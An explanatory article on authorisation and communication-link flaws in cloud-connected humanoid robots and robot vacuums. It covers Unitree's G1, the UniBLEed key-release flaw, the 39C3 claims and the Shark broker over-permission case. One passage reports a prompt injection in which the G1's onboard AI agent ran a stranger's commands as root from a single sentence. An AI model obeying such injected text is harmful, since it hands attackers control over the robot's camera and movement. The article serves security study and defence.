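# Cloud permission and communication link vulnerabilities in cloud-controlled humanoid robots

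## What the cloud does for a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, and is meant to move through rooms and handle objects designed for people. Many humanoids connect over the internet to remote computers, known as the cloud, for user accounts, conversation, software updates, monitoring and sometimes decisions about movement. This saves money and makes the robots easier to improve, since the maker can change a program in one data centre and every robot benefits at once. It may also allow someone far from the robot to look through its cameras or make it walk.

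A cloud permission vulnerability is a flaw in how a server checks who may do what to which robot. A communication link vulnerability is a flaw in a radio or internet connection between the robot and the phones and servers it exchanges data with. Most of the public evidence on either concerns one manufacturer, Unitree Robotics of Hangzhou, China, and much of it concerns the G1, a Unitree humanoid that outside researchers have taken apart.

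### Why balance stays on board

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance. Sensors measure the joint angles and the tilt of the body, a program computes new joint commands, and the motors carry them out. The control rate is the number of times this cycle repeats per second, measured in hertz (Hz). An anonymous set of developer notes on the G1, *open questions*, gives 50 Hz as the default for GR00T-WBC, a whole-body controller that developers use on the robot.

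At 50 Hz, the robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. According to the same notes, a computer much faster than the G1's own took about 3.5 milliseconds per cycle, which leaves about 16 for everything else. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if that computer were in a data centre, the signal's round trip alone would use up the remaining time at a distance of about 1,600 kilometres. Delays from Wi-Fi, routers and other traffic would reduce the maximum distance further.

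Real networks add all of these unevenly. In *CloudMinds demoes XR-1 humanoid robot using 5G, scales up for fleets* (Demaitre, 2019), Robert Zhang, co-founder of the robot company CloudMinds, said that evening video streaming made remote control "a challenge". He added that his company had stayed away from drones and self-driving vehicles because, at those speeds, "a split-second miss would result in catastrophic failures". A walking robot has a milder form of the same problem. An average delay of 10 milliseconds helps it little if one command in a hundred takes 200 milliseconds to arrive.

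The 50 Hz figure deserves some caution because it comes from unsigned notes and describes an add-on controller. Unitree's own walking software may run at a different rate. A higher rate would leave less time for each cycle, such as 2 milliseconds at 500 Hz.

Much of the robot's other work can wait. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that a G1 sends a status report to outside servers every 300 seconds, which is enough time for 15,000 balance cycles at 50 Hz. A person talking to a robot will tolerate a second's pause before it answers, and an update can run overnight. The largest language models also need far more memory than a robot carries. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a study from the security firm Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found that the main motion program on his G1 kept about one and a half processor cores busy, while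 the chat program occupied 70 megabytes of memory. No large language model fits in 70 megabytes, so the robot's replies have to be generated elsewhere, and he observed the chat program holding a connection to an outside server.

### Three degrees of dependence

Makers differ in how much of the remaining work they assign to remote computers. A cloud-assisted robot computes its own movements and uses the cloud for services such as accounts, conversation and updates. If the connection fails, it still stands but may be unable to hold a conversation. With remote operation, a person elsewhere watches the robot's video and steers it, usually through broad instructions such as "walk forward", while onboard software keeps it balanced. Robots depend most on remote computers when they use a policy server, which turns their camera images and joint readings into their next movements.

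One machine can work in all of these ways. Unitree lists remote operation among the main functions of the G1's cloud service. Hugging Face's developer guide *Unitree G1* also provides software for steering the robot remotely or training a movement policy for it. Whether a robot is cloud-controlled therefore often depends on how it is being used, so it is more useful to ask what an intruder would gain at a given time. On a cloud-assisted robot, an intruder could get data and conversations and issue whatever high-level commands the cloud may send. During remote operation, the intruder could also see a live view and steer the robot. An intruder who takes over a policy server could choose the robot's movements directly.

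### CloudMinds, the early case

CloudMinds, which Bill Huang and Robert Zhang founded in 2015, tried to run nearly all of a robot's intelligence in the cloud. In *An Operational Platform of Cloud Robotics*, Huang defined a cloud robot as one whose "brains" are in the cloud and whose "nerve" is a fast global backbone network. According to CloudMinds' *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2019), a draft prospectus for a US share listing, the company ran face and object recognition, speech, language, navigation and motion planning in its data centres. Each robot carried a smartphone-like controller that processed some sensor data locally, sent it to the data centre and turned the returned commands into action. The controllers also fitted other makers' robots, including SoftBank's Pepper.

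Even here, the fast control loops ran on the robot. A central control unit inside the company's own wheeled humanoid, the XR-1, controlled its more than 30 motorised joints. Zhang told Demaitre that the robots performed time-sensitive and mission-critical tasks locally.

The cloud software computed a confidence score for its results. When the score fell below a threshold, the software alerted a human supervisor, who saw the context and sent the robot a corrected answer. Supervisors could also disconnect a malfunctioning robot from the system. In 2019 Zhang expected one employee to watch two or three robots at first and hundreds later. A CloudMinds robot moved between cloud assistance and human help, perhaps several times in one conversation, and the visitor had no obvious way to tell.

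CloudMinds kept its robots off the public internet to protect them from intruders. Zhang summarized the approach as "people can't hack what they can't see". According to The Robot Report, the company's private network ran over ordinary mobile operators' 4G and early 5G systems, and a robot had to pass two checks to join. The operator's equipment first verified a special SIM card in the robot's controller. CloudMinds' software then checked the device against a list of permitted machines, which the company kept on a blockchain so that no single server held it. One controller model ran two operating systems, one for the public internet and one for the private network.

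These claims come from the vendor, which made them to investors and a trade reporter, although it also cites a 2016 certification under a standard of China's Ministry of Public Security. If they are accurate, the design would stop a stranger on the internet from sending a message to a robot. It protects much less against insiders, because one switching system carried the sound and video of every connected robot and stored operating data as training material. The company's staff, or anyone who obtained a staff member's access, were therefore at the point where all this data came together.

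Such a robot also depends on its maker staying in business. The United States put CloudMinds on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2020. Li reported in *Chinese humanoid robot unicorn Dataa Robotics in turmoil despite fresh partnership deal* that by spring 2025 the company, renamed Dataa Robotics, faced lawsuits and unpaid wages. Dataa denied that it was closing and blamed a short-term cash crisis, according to Qiao (2025) in *Chinese Robot Unicorn Dataa Denies Shutdown Rumors, Says It’s Navigating Tough Times*. If a robot recognises faces and speech only through its maker's data centre, it loses both abilities when the servers are no longer paid for, even without an attack.

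### The basic security terms

The two checks on the CloudMinds network were forms of authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request. A password does this for a person, and a certificate, a small file that identifies a device, can do it for a robot. Authorisation is a separate check on whether that party may perform a particular action on a particular robot. If a server correctly identifies a request as coming from Anna's account but then lets her steer Ben's robot, authentication has worked and authorisation has failed. To authorise requests correctly, the cloud needs a reliable record of which robot belongs to which account, known as the ownership binding.

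Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects a message in transit but does not establish whether the sender was allowed to send it, so a robot can obey a properly encrypted command from an unauthorized sender.

Root access is full control of a computer's operating system. A person with root access to a robot's computer can read every stored file, replace any program and switch off protections that the software enforces. A CVE is the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability. For example, Mayoral-Vilches lists CVE-2023-52660, a fault in the camera software for the G1's main chip. A program already running on the device could use this fault to make the system fail. Whether a given robot has the fault depends on which version of the software its maker installed.

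### The Unitree G1 from the inside

Unitree's G1 is the best-documented humanoid of this kind, because the company publishes an architecture page for developers, and outsiders have checked parts of it. Unitree divides the system into the robot, a phone app and a cloud service.

The G1 EDU, the version for developers, has two computers. One runs Unitree's motion program and is closed to customers, and the other runs customers' own software. AgiBot's *On-board Computer*, a documentation page for the X2 Ultra humanoid, similarly lists separate units for motion, interaction and development. It prohibits customers from building or running their own programs on the motion unit because of the safety risk. This rule is meant to prevent accidents and does not keep intruders out. The G1's two computers share an internal network. An independent owner's notes, *Unitree Explore App*, describe a tablet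 that joined the developer computer's Wi-Fi and made the robot walk, because it could reach the motion computer through that network.

The programs inside the robot exchange data through DDS, a message system in which one program publishes data on a topic, such as joint positions, and any program that subscribes to that topic receives it. Unitree uses this publish-and-subscribe pattern for continuous data. To switch functions on and off, one program sends a request and another replies.

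The robot communicates through several channels. An MQTT message broker, a server that passes messages by named topic, handles fault reports, software upgrades and the short exchange that lets an app and a robot find each other before a video session. The app and Unitree's website connect to a separate web service that records which user owns each robot. The video session runs over WebRTC, a standard for live video and data between two devices, and carries sound, video, the robot's laser-scanner map of its surroundings, its motion status and the control commands. The app and robot connect directly when they can. Otherwise, a relay server forwards the traffic, and Unitree says the server neither collects nor analyses it. Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio, is used for network setup and for what Unitree calls security verification.

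Unitree also says that the G1 connects to the cloud only after the user authorises it. Mayoral-Vilches disputes this after recording connections within seconds of start-up and finding no way to give or refuse consent.

### One spoken request, from microphone to movement

Suppose a visitor says to a G1, "Wave to the children." No known public document traces such a request from end to end. The account below draws on Unitree's pages and the programs that Mayoral-Vilches observed running, and its middle steps are partly inference.

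1. The robot's voice program picks up the sentence. Mayoral-Vilches found it capturing sound continuously from two microphones. Unitree's architecture page mentions no check on who is speaking, so anyone within earshot can probably start the process.

2. The sound passes onto the DDS system, the first link in the chain, though one inside the robot. Speech recognition seems to happen on board. Mayoral-Vilches places it there in his diagram of the G1, and the voice program's 1.15 gigabytes of memory would leave room for a speech model.

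3. The chat program sends the request to an outside server, over the owner's Wi-Fi and router and then the internet. This is the most exposed link on the route. It is also where a permission check shows up in the evidence. When Mayoral-Vilches had a program on the robot try to connect to that server on its own, the server dropped the connection, and he concluded that it uses its own method of authentication.

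4. A language model composes an answer and, presumably, picks an action from those the robot can perform. The answer travels back over the same internet link. At this point the robot ought to verify that the reply comes from the right server and that nobody altered it on the way.

5. A program on the robot passes the chosen action to the motion software, again over DDS and most likely in the question-and-answer form that Unitree uses for switching functions. Unitree's description names no check on which program may ask for a movement.

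6. The motion program works out the joint movements for a wave and fits them into the balance cycle, which has been running all along.

The same wave command takes a different path when sent from the phone app. The owner logs in, which is authentication. The web service then checks whether the account owns the robot, and if implemented properly, this is also the authorisation check. The broker then helps the phone and robot find each other, and the command reaches the robot over WebRTC.

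*SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), recommends that designers make every interface enforce rules on who may communicate, what they may send, what safe bounds it must stay within, and what is recorded. By that standard, the public documentation of the spoken route is thin, showing a permission check at only one of its links. The robot may well perform other checks, but an owner cannot tell from the public documents.

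### Four places an attacker can stand

Where an attacker starts decides which of these checks stands in the way, and how many robots lie behind it.

The most ordinary attacker may be someone with an account on the cloud service. This person signs up like any customer, may not own a robot, and can be anywhere with an internet connection. They send the service ordinary requests that name somebody else's robot. Authentication doesn't stop them because the account is real, so the service must also check that the account is authorised to access that robot, using the binding between each robot and its owner's account. If this check is missing for one robot, it is probably missing for all of them, because the same server code handles every request.

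An on-path attacker controls a point between two communicating devices, such as a hotel's Wi-Fi router or equipment at an internet provider, and can read, change, delay or drop the traffic passing through it. Good encryption and proof of the server's identity prevent the attacker from reading or changing the traffic, but not from delaying or dropping it, which is one more reason for makers to run balance control on the robot itself. The attacker can reach only the robots whose traffic crosses that point, which may be many if it is close to the maker's servers.

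An attacker within range of a robot's Bluetooth or Wi-Fi needs no account or internet access. They can reach any robot nearby, whether a single one in a shop or a whole row at a trade fair. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because they work outside secured buildings, where strangers can walk up to them. It is less clear how often the robots are open to a nearby connection. According to the owner's notes in *Unitree Explore App*, the G1 does not announce itself over Bluetooth all the time, and pairing starts when someone taps "Add Robot" in the app.

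Someone with the manufacturer's access may be an employee, a contractor, or a thief using an employee's credentials. The checks offer little help against them because the system is supposed to let them in. The access that support staff use to diagnose a fault may also open a camera, and the update channel used to repair every robot can also be used to alter them all. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) names credentials, cloud services and update channels as the likely targets once AI moves into machines, and all three can give an attacker the manufacturer's access.

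Attackers can also use one kind of access to gain another. A buyer can open a G1's chest plate, reach its main board and study the software. On his own robot, Mayoral-Vilches found the files it uses to identify itself to Unitree's servers. He did not show that they gave access to anything beyond that robot's own connection, but buying the robot had already given him a device that Unitree's cloud recognizes.

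## How the cloud decides whose account may command a robot

Other people's robots depend on the cloud's ownership check for protection from an attacker with an ordinary customer account. Researchers reported failures at or near this step in Unitree's cloud in December 2025 and August 2026.

### From a new account to a moving robot

Makers of connected devices usually follow much the same sequence, though the details differ. Suppose Anna has bought a humanoid and wants to steer it from her phone.

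A customer first registers an account with an email address and a password. Registration is normally free and open to people who own no robot. It lets the server recognise the customer next time, but gives the server no information about any robot.

Anna then adds her robot to the account, and the server stores an ownership binding, a record that pairs her account number with the robot's serial number. Before storing it, the server needs some evidence that she has the robot. A serial number is poor evidence because makers often print it on the casing and assign numbers in order. A code that the robot sends over Bluetooth, or a button she has to press on its body, shows at least that she is standing next to it. The server should also refuse any further claim on the robot until Anna gives it up. Otherwise, a visitor at a trade fair could take over a robot on display by claiming it again.

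When Anna logs in, the server checks her password and returns a token, a short piece of data that contains her account number and an expiry time. The server signs the token so that it can detect any later change. Her app attaches the token to every request so that she doesn't have to type her password each time. Anyone who has the token can use it.

When Anna taps a button to start the robot's camera, her app sends a request containing the token, the robot's serial number and the action she wants. The server's signature protects the token but not the serial number, so Anna could alter her app to send that of Ben's robot instead. The serial number only identifies the robot she is asking for, so the server has to look up the binding itself to check that she is entitled to control it.

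If the request passes, the server helps the phone and robot connect, and Anna can start sending commands. Because a Unitree app and robot connect directly where they can, the cloud checks permission at the start and may never handle the individual commands. If it approves the wrong person, it has no later chance to refuse a particular movement.

### The rule and its four terms

The server should allow a request only if the user is authenticated, has a binding to this robot and has permission for this action, and that permission has not expired. For an account *u*, a robot *r*, an action *a* and a time *t*:

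allow(*u*, *r*, *a*, *t*) = authenticated(*u*) AND bound(*u*, *r*) AND permitted(*u*, *r*, *a*) AND *t* < expiry(*u*, *r*, *a*)

Because AND joins the terms, the server refuses a request if any one of them is false. Skipping a check has the same effect as treating its term as always true, and the remaining terms can't make up for it. A failed lookup has to count as false too. Otherwise, when the ownership database goes down, every robot is open to accounts that don't own it.

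Without authentication, anyone who can reach the service can use it. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams, had this problem on its own Wi-Fi network. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), anyone connected to that network could open the robot's control page without logging in, watch its cameras and steer it. An attacker had to be within Wi-Fi range, but could exploit the same flaw in a cloud service from anywhere.

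If the server doesn't check the binding between account and robot, every customer can act as the owner of every robot. In a service with 10,000 accounts and 5,000 robots, each with one owner, a server that checks the binding accepts 5,000 pairings of account and robot, while one that doesn't accepts all 50 million. The mistake is easy to overlook because honest customers only request their own robots, so the app works normally for them. A tester can find it by logging in with one account and requesting a robot that belongs to another. Security specialists call this fault broken object-level authorisation, and it is common in web services of all kinds.

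Permissions matter once several people share a robot. A hotel might give its receptionist an account that can start a greeting routine. If the server checks only that the account is linked to the robot, the receptionist can also open the camera at night, add new users or install software. The principle of least privilege would limit the account to starting the greeting.

Designers can get expiry wrong even when they remember to include it. Say a firm rents a humanoid to Ben until six on Sunday evening, and at half past five the server gives his app a token that is valid for 24 hours. If the server copied the binding into the token, Ben can still steer the robot on Monday afternoon, when another customer may have it. Looking up the binding for each request prevents him from starting a new session after the rental ends. A session already running over a direct connection is harder to stop, because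 the robot must either end it on its own or be able to receive an instruction from the server to end it. The same problems arise when a robot is resold or an employee leaves.

### UniBLEed: a key for any account that asked

The best-documented failure of the binding check in a humanoid is CVE-2026-76640, in Unitree's G1 EDU. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme published it on 27 August 2026 in his write-up *UniBLEed*, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) carefully summarizes it. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running one's own program on somebody else's machine.) According to the Russian security magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), Laflamme reproduced his findings on four robots.

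During setup of a Unitree robot, the owner's phone sends the robot a Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth, which the robot should accept only from its owner. But the robot may not have an internet connection yet, since setup is meant to provide one, so it can't look up its owner in the cloud. The phone does have a connection, so Unitree used it to relay messages between the robot and the cloud.

The robot holds a secret AES key, which both encrypts and decrypts data. It can give a nearby phone a copy of this key encrypted with RSA, a method in which data encrypted with a public key can be decrypted only with the matching private key. Unitree's cloud holds that private key. The phone forwards the encrypted copy to the cloud, which decrypts it and sends back the AES key. The phone then uses the AES key to authenticate itself to the robot, which accepts new Wi-Fi settings only after this step.

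The robot would send the encrypted copy to any device in Bluetooth range, even an unpaired one. The copy is useless to a stranger as long as the cloud decrypts it only for the owner, so security depends entirely on the server enforcing that restriction.

Laflamme found that the server required a valid Unitree account (authenticated(*u*)) but did not check whether that account owned the robot (bound(*u*, *r*)). Anyone could register for free, collect the encrypted key from a nearby G1 EDU, and receive the usable key from Unitree.

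One plausible cause of the gap is the order of events during setup. When Anna unpacks a new robot, no account is bound to it yet, so a server that always required a binding would lock out every new customer. The server needs one rule for an unclaimed robot, which releases the key to the first account that proves possession and then records the binding. It needs a stricter rule for a robot that already has an owner. If the programmers write only the lenient rule, every customer's setup works and nobody complains. This is a guess, and Unitree's programmers may have made a different mistake.

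### Why strong encryption did not help

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Laflamme had to break either form of encryption. The AES key is 128 bits long, so trying every possible key at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years. A longer key would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker did not have to guess it.

The private RSA key did not leak either. Laflamme, quoted in Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), writes that "only Unitree owns the RSA private key capable of opening it", and that this was safe in theory. But the attacker didn't need the key if the server would use it for any account holder, no matter whose data was submitted. Paganini calls the server a "decryption oracle", the usual term for a system that decrypts whatever people submit to it.

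Encryption leaves open who should hold the key, and in this design the ownership check was supposed to settle that question.

The attacker had to be near the robot at least once to collect the encrypted key, which limited the damage considerably. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, points out that both attacks Laflamme described need close proximity. The missing check therefore let someone in the same room attack a robot without any connection to its owner, but it did not let someone in another country pick a robot at random.

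### One key for Bluetooth and for remote sessions

The AES key that protected Wi-Fi setup also protected the start of the sessions in which people watch and steer the robot. According to the write-up, the key "unlocks both the BLE protocol and the WebRTC signaling channels". Signalling is the exchange through which the app and the robot find each other before a video session.

Unitree probably uses a single key for both channels because it is simpler. On each channel, the robot must check whether the app belongs to someone the cloud has approved, and the robot and the app already share a secret that can prove this. This means storing one key on the robot, making one request to the server and maintaining one piece of code in the app.

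The drawback is that a mistake in protecting the key on one channel also weakens the other. An attacker who obtained the key through Bluetooth setup also had part of what a remote session requires. The accounts of Laflamme's work do not show him using the key to start a session over the internet, where he would also have had to get past Unitree's broker and its checks, so this remains a risk rather than a finding. The usual remedy is to derive a separate key for each purpose from one master secret, using a one-way calculation. The server could then release a key that works only for Wi-Fi setup and expires after a few minutes.

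With the key, Laflamme made the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. He then used a memory flaw in its Bluetooth software, along with information from a separate flaw, CVE-2026-76639, to gain root access to the computer that runs its movements, camera and speaker. He says an intruder with this access could, among other things, spy on people, tamper with the robot's perception and switch off its collision detection. He puts the robot's weight at about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

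Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range. He tested this with only two robots in one room, which is too few to show how far such an attack would spread in a warehouse. The attack also relied on the cloud, because it needed a key for the next robot. According to The Hacker News, Laflamme said that Unitree's fix to the ownership check stopped the attack in the exact form he had demonstrated.

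### What Unitree repaired, and what remained open

In May 2026, Laflamme found that Unitree's cloud did not check whether an account owned a robot before returning the key. Unitree added the check between 1 July and 6 August, according to his timeline as quoted by Paganini, and before the write-up came out. Because the fix was made on the server, it reached every customer at once, with no action on their part. Paganini reports that Laflamme described working with the company as close to ideal.

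The repair does not cancel keys that the server had already given out. According to The Hacker News, when Laflamme published, the attack still worked for someone who had an account bound to the target robot or already held its key. Keys collected before July therefore still worked, at least until new firmware (the robot's built-in software) blocked the later steps of the attack. Unitree could fix this by giving each robot a new key, but the published reports do not mention that it has.

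Owners could also still obtain the key to their own robot at the time of disclosure. The formula permits this because the owner is authenticated and has the binding. Many owners would consider this access their right, and researchers and tinkerers rely on it. But someone who steals an owner's password, or a former owner who fetched the key before selling the robot, could exploit the remaining flaws. After July, the owner's account became the key's main protection, so a weak account password matters more than before.

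It is less certain whether the robot's own software has been fixed. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the flaws and had asked Unitree to identify one. On 2 September, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said whether they were in the public firmware. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I., a small British news site, had reported Laflamme as saying that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version reportedly blocks the attack, though he had not tested it himself. Owners have good reason to install that version or a later one, but so far the only evidence that it works is this second-hand report.

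Sources also disagree about the reward. Paganini quotes Laflamme's timeline, in which Unitree paid $5,000 on 6 August, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the other. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a total of $6,700. A later payment might explain the difference, but neither article mentions one.

It is unclear which robots had the flaws. The title of Laflamme's write-up refers to "any" G1, but Хакер lists only the G1 EDU with hardware revision 1.0 and firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The Hacker News notes that nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models share the problem. The cloud gap was on the server, so in principle it could have affected any model that used the same key service. Whether the attack could then continue would depend on that model's Bluetooth software.

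The public vulnerability records leave out the cloud's role. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cyber security agency, describes the flaws in the robot's Bluetooth and Wi-Fi setup code and scores them 7.7 out of 10 under the current severity system. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* describes the same flaws, and neither entry mentions the server. Both describe an attacker without credentials, whereas the attack that Laflamme demonstrated used a free account, and after July it required the owner's account or an old key. Someone who managed a fleet of G1s using only these records would learn that the firmware needed an update, but not that Unitree had for some time been giving the robots' keys to strangers.

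### The 39C3 claim: any G1 on the internet

In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented an earlier and much bigger claim at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress (39C3), a large annual hackers' conference in Germany. *Skynet Starter Kit*, their security assessment of Unitree's robots, reports that they used a flaw in Unitree's cloud management services to take over any G1 connected to the internet. If that is right, an attacker could take over every online G1 without being near it.

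The G1 carries an AI agent, a language model that can trigger functions on the robot. According to their published abstract, the researchers got this agent to run their own commands with root access by giving it a single spoken or typed sentence. In this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, the model treats text as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no right to give one. They write that the injection and the cloud flaw together formed a full path to controlling the robot over the internet, including its camera stream and speaker. The abstract does not explain how the injection and the cloud flaw connect. Presumably the flaw let the researchers send text to a robot that wasn't theirs, and the agent then ran their commands.

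If so, the binding check failed in the cloud and the permission check failed in the agent. The cloud should have refused a stranger's connection, and the agent should not have been able to run commands as root for anyone, including the owner. Fixing the cloud would stop a distant stranger from using this path, but someone standing in front of the robot could still speak the sentence.

The evidence is uneven. The speakers say they demonstrate how a nearby attacker hijacks a robot through Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and another short-range radio link. For the cloud attack, the abstract states the result but does not describe the flaw, how many robots they tested or whether Unitree had repaired it. The scope of the cloud claim also varies, with one passage referring to any Unitree G1 and another to any Unitree robot connected to the internet, which would include the company's robot dogs.

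The claim that an attacker can control any robot is hard to prove, because nobody can lawfully test it by taking over strangers' robots. Researchers normally buy two robots, or use two accounts, and show that one account can control the other's robot. They then argue that the result applies to every customer because the server runs the same code for all of them. This argument is usually sound, and it is how most flaws of this type are found. It can fail if the maker runs separate servers for different regions, or if some models or firmware versions handle the request differently. A fuller account of the test would let outsiders judge how far the result extends.

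Unitree does not appear to have responded publicly to the talk's cloud claim, whereas the UniBLEed case has a timeline, a repair and a payment. Without a response, it is unclear whether the two disclosures concern the same weakness. Laflamme found the ownership gap in May 2026, about five months after the talk. If the speakers had used that gap, Unitree left it open in the meantime, and if they had used a different one, its cloud had at least two faults that exposed customers' robots to strangers. The speakers' claim of access from anywhere suggests a different route, since Laflamme had to start within Bluetooth range, but their abstract is too brief to settle it. The check that Unitree added in July covers the release of the robot's key, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the rest of its cloud makes the same check.

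## Device credentials and permissions across a fleet

Robots also contact the cloud when nobody is logged in, such as when a G1 sends a status report. The server can't use Anna's password or token to identify the robot, so it relies on a credential stored in the robot. The server must limit that credential to one robot, just as it should limit Anna's account to the robots she owns. In 2026, a security researcher and a customer separately found that two makers of robot vacuums had not limited their credentials this way.

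### How a robot identifies itself

Many makers give each robot its own key pair and certificate during manufacture. The private key stays on the robot. The certificate contains the public key and the robot's identity, and the maker signs it so that any alteration can be detected. When the robot connects, it uses the private key to sign data unique to that connection, and the server verifies the signature with the public key. Someone listening on the network can't use what they capture to connect as the robot later. In mutual TLS, the robot also checks the server's certificate during the same exchange.

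Some makers use a token as a credential, as DJI did for its Romo vacuum, and anyone who copies the token can use it. A certificate is not much safer if the robot stores the private key alongside it in ordinary files, because someone with physical access to the robot can copy both.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out a message broker and keeps a register of each customer's devices. AWS's *Connect and publish policy examples* gives a rule that lets a device connect only if its name is in the register and linked to the certificate it presents. The link is needed because a device supplies its own name when it connects, and AWS warns that its broker does not check that name by itself. A rule that relied on the name alone would let one device use another's name and knock the real one offline. Trusting the serial number in Anna's request would be the same mistake.

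A robot may need services besides the broker, such as storage for video or house maps. On AWS, it can use its certificate to obtain short-lived credentials for them. These credentials have their own permissions, and AWS's *Role alias overly permissive* describes an automatic check for credentials that allow too much. A maker could therefore set every broker rule correctly and still let one robot open every customer's stored maps.

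### What a robot may publish and read

Once a robot has connected, the broker has to decide which topics it may use. Suppose robot 4711 publishes its battery level on a topic called "robots/4711/status" and reads instructions from "robots/4711/commands". Each time the robot asks to publish or subscribe, the broker compares the topic with a rule attached to the robot's certificate. In words, the rule might take one of these forms:

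- **Correct:** a device may connect only under the name registered for its certificate, and may publish and read only on topics that contain that name.
- **Over-broad:** any device with a valid certificate may publish and read on the topics of every device.

A stolen certificate for robot 4711 gives the thief access to only that robot under the correct rule, but to the whole fleet under the over-broad one. The binding check is simpler here than for accounts because the robot named in the topic must be the connected robot.

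In AWS's rule language, the correct and over-broad rules differ by only a few characters. The correct one has a placeholder that the broker replaces with the connecting device's name, while the over-broad one has a wildcard there, which matches anything. AWS's *Amazon IoT policies overly permissive* shows that wildcards can be safe elsewhere. A device's rule may have one after the device's name, to cover all of its own topics. The device may also have very wide permission to receive messages, since the broker only delivers messages from topics the device was allowed to subscribe to. As with a missing binding check, a test with only one robot would not reveal the over-broad rule.

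A stranger who can subscribe to a robot's topics can learn what it reports, which may include its location and what it sees. If the stranger can also publish to those topics, they may be able to change what the robot does. AWS also stores each machine's current and desired state in a cloud document called the device shadow. A machine picks up changes to this document when it is online, so someone who can edit another robot's shadow can send that robot instructions without connecting to it directly.

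### Shark: one vacuum's certificate, other people's vacuums

The two cases below concern robot vacuums, which use the same kind of cloud design as Unitree's G1 humanoid. Each robot holds a credential and exchanges messages with a central broker.

The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Shark flaw. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 bought a Shark robot vacuum, copied the certificate and key stored in it, and used them to connect to the broker that its maker, SharkNinja, runs on AWS. The broker let him read messages from other customers' machines and publish to them, when it should have limited him to his own vacuum's topics.

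Shark's firmware made the consequences worse because many of the vacuums run the text in one field of their device shadow as an operating-system command with root access. tokay0 used the copied certificate to write to the shadow of a different Shark model he had also bought, and took control of the vacuum. He then watched its camera while it drove around. The vacuums he tested also stored maps of the home and the unencrypted Wi-Fi password.

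The attack on Shark vacuums requires physical access to one vacuum, but an attacker can buy one in a shop, copy its certificate at home, and do the rest over the internet. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* argues that the need for physical access makes the attack considerably harder, but it mainly rules out casual intruders.

The Shark vacuum model that tokay0 attacked had a correctly limited certificate, so a thief could not have used it against other machines. The model still obeyed commands from elsewhere, because a vacuum's certificate restricts what it may send, not what others may send to it. New machines with corrected permissions therefore remain exposed until the maker also corrects the permissions on old ones.

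It's unclear which vacuums had the dangerous certificates because two reports conflict. According to The Hacker News, the model with correctly limited permissions had firmware several years newer, and tokay0 inferred that SharkNinja had fixed the permissions for later machines without updating the earlier ones. CyberInsider reports that the limited model had older firmware, which would mean the fault was introduced later. The Hacker News version is somewhat more likely because the site attributes it to tokay0 himself.

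### How many vacuums were at risk

Over 24 hours, tokay0 watched the broker traffic in one AWS region, a geographic division of Amazon's cloud, and saw 1,517,605 different serial numbers, although the title of his post refers to millions of vacuums. Of these devices, 673,816 (44%) sent a reply linked to the command feature, which he took as a sign that they would run commands sent to them.

The researcher observed those machines without taking them over. He compromised one of his own vacuums using the certificate from another he owned. The replies make it likely that a large share of the others were vulnerable, but nobody has confirmed this for each machine, and some may have had other protections. The total could also be higher, as the researcher believes, because he watched only one region and some vacuums were probably switched off that day.

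News reports differ on what prompted the vacuums' replies. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* and Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026) say the vacuums responded to a "command probe", which would mean somebody sent a command to hundreds of thousands of strangers' machines. The Hacker News and Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) describe only watching the traffic. This fits better with tokay0's statement that he tested the attack only on his own vacuums. In that case, the vacuums were presumably answering SharkNinja's own routine messages.

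The one effective limit on each certificate's reach was that it worked only in its own AWS region. An attacker would have needed a certificate from another region to target vacuums there.

### SharkNinja's response

By his own account, tokay0 contacted SharkNinja on 1 March 2026 and sent the details on 11 March. The company confirmed receipt the next day and told him in late April that the report was under review. In July it promised to send him a completion date by the 10th but did not. He published his findings on 13 July, leaving out his scripts. He says the company played down the severity and questioned whether the flaw should have a CVE.

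The repair followed within a week, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the researcher records the flaw as patched on 20 July. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability", but the statement quoted in the press does not include the company's own count of affected machines. Vacuum Wars and Modern Robotics & A.I. both report that there is no public evidence of criminals using the flaw. That is mildly reassuring, but SharkNinja is best placed to look for such evidence, and its quoted statement does not mention a search.

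Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security firm Finite State, told Rogerson that this was "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The broker recognised a genuine Shark certificate but did not check whether it belonged to the vacuum receiving the command.

### DJI Romo: an owner with a game controller

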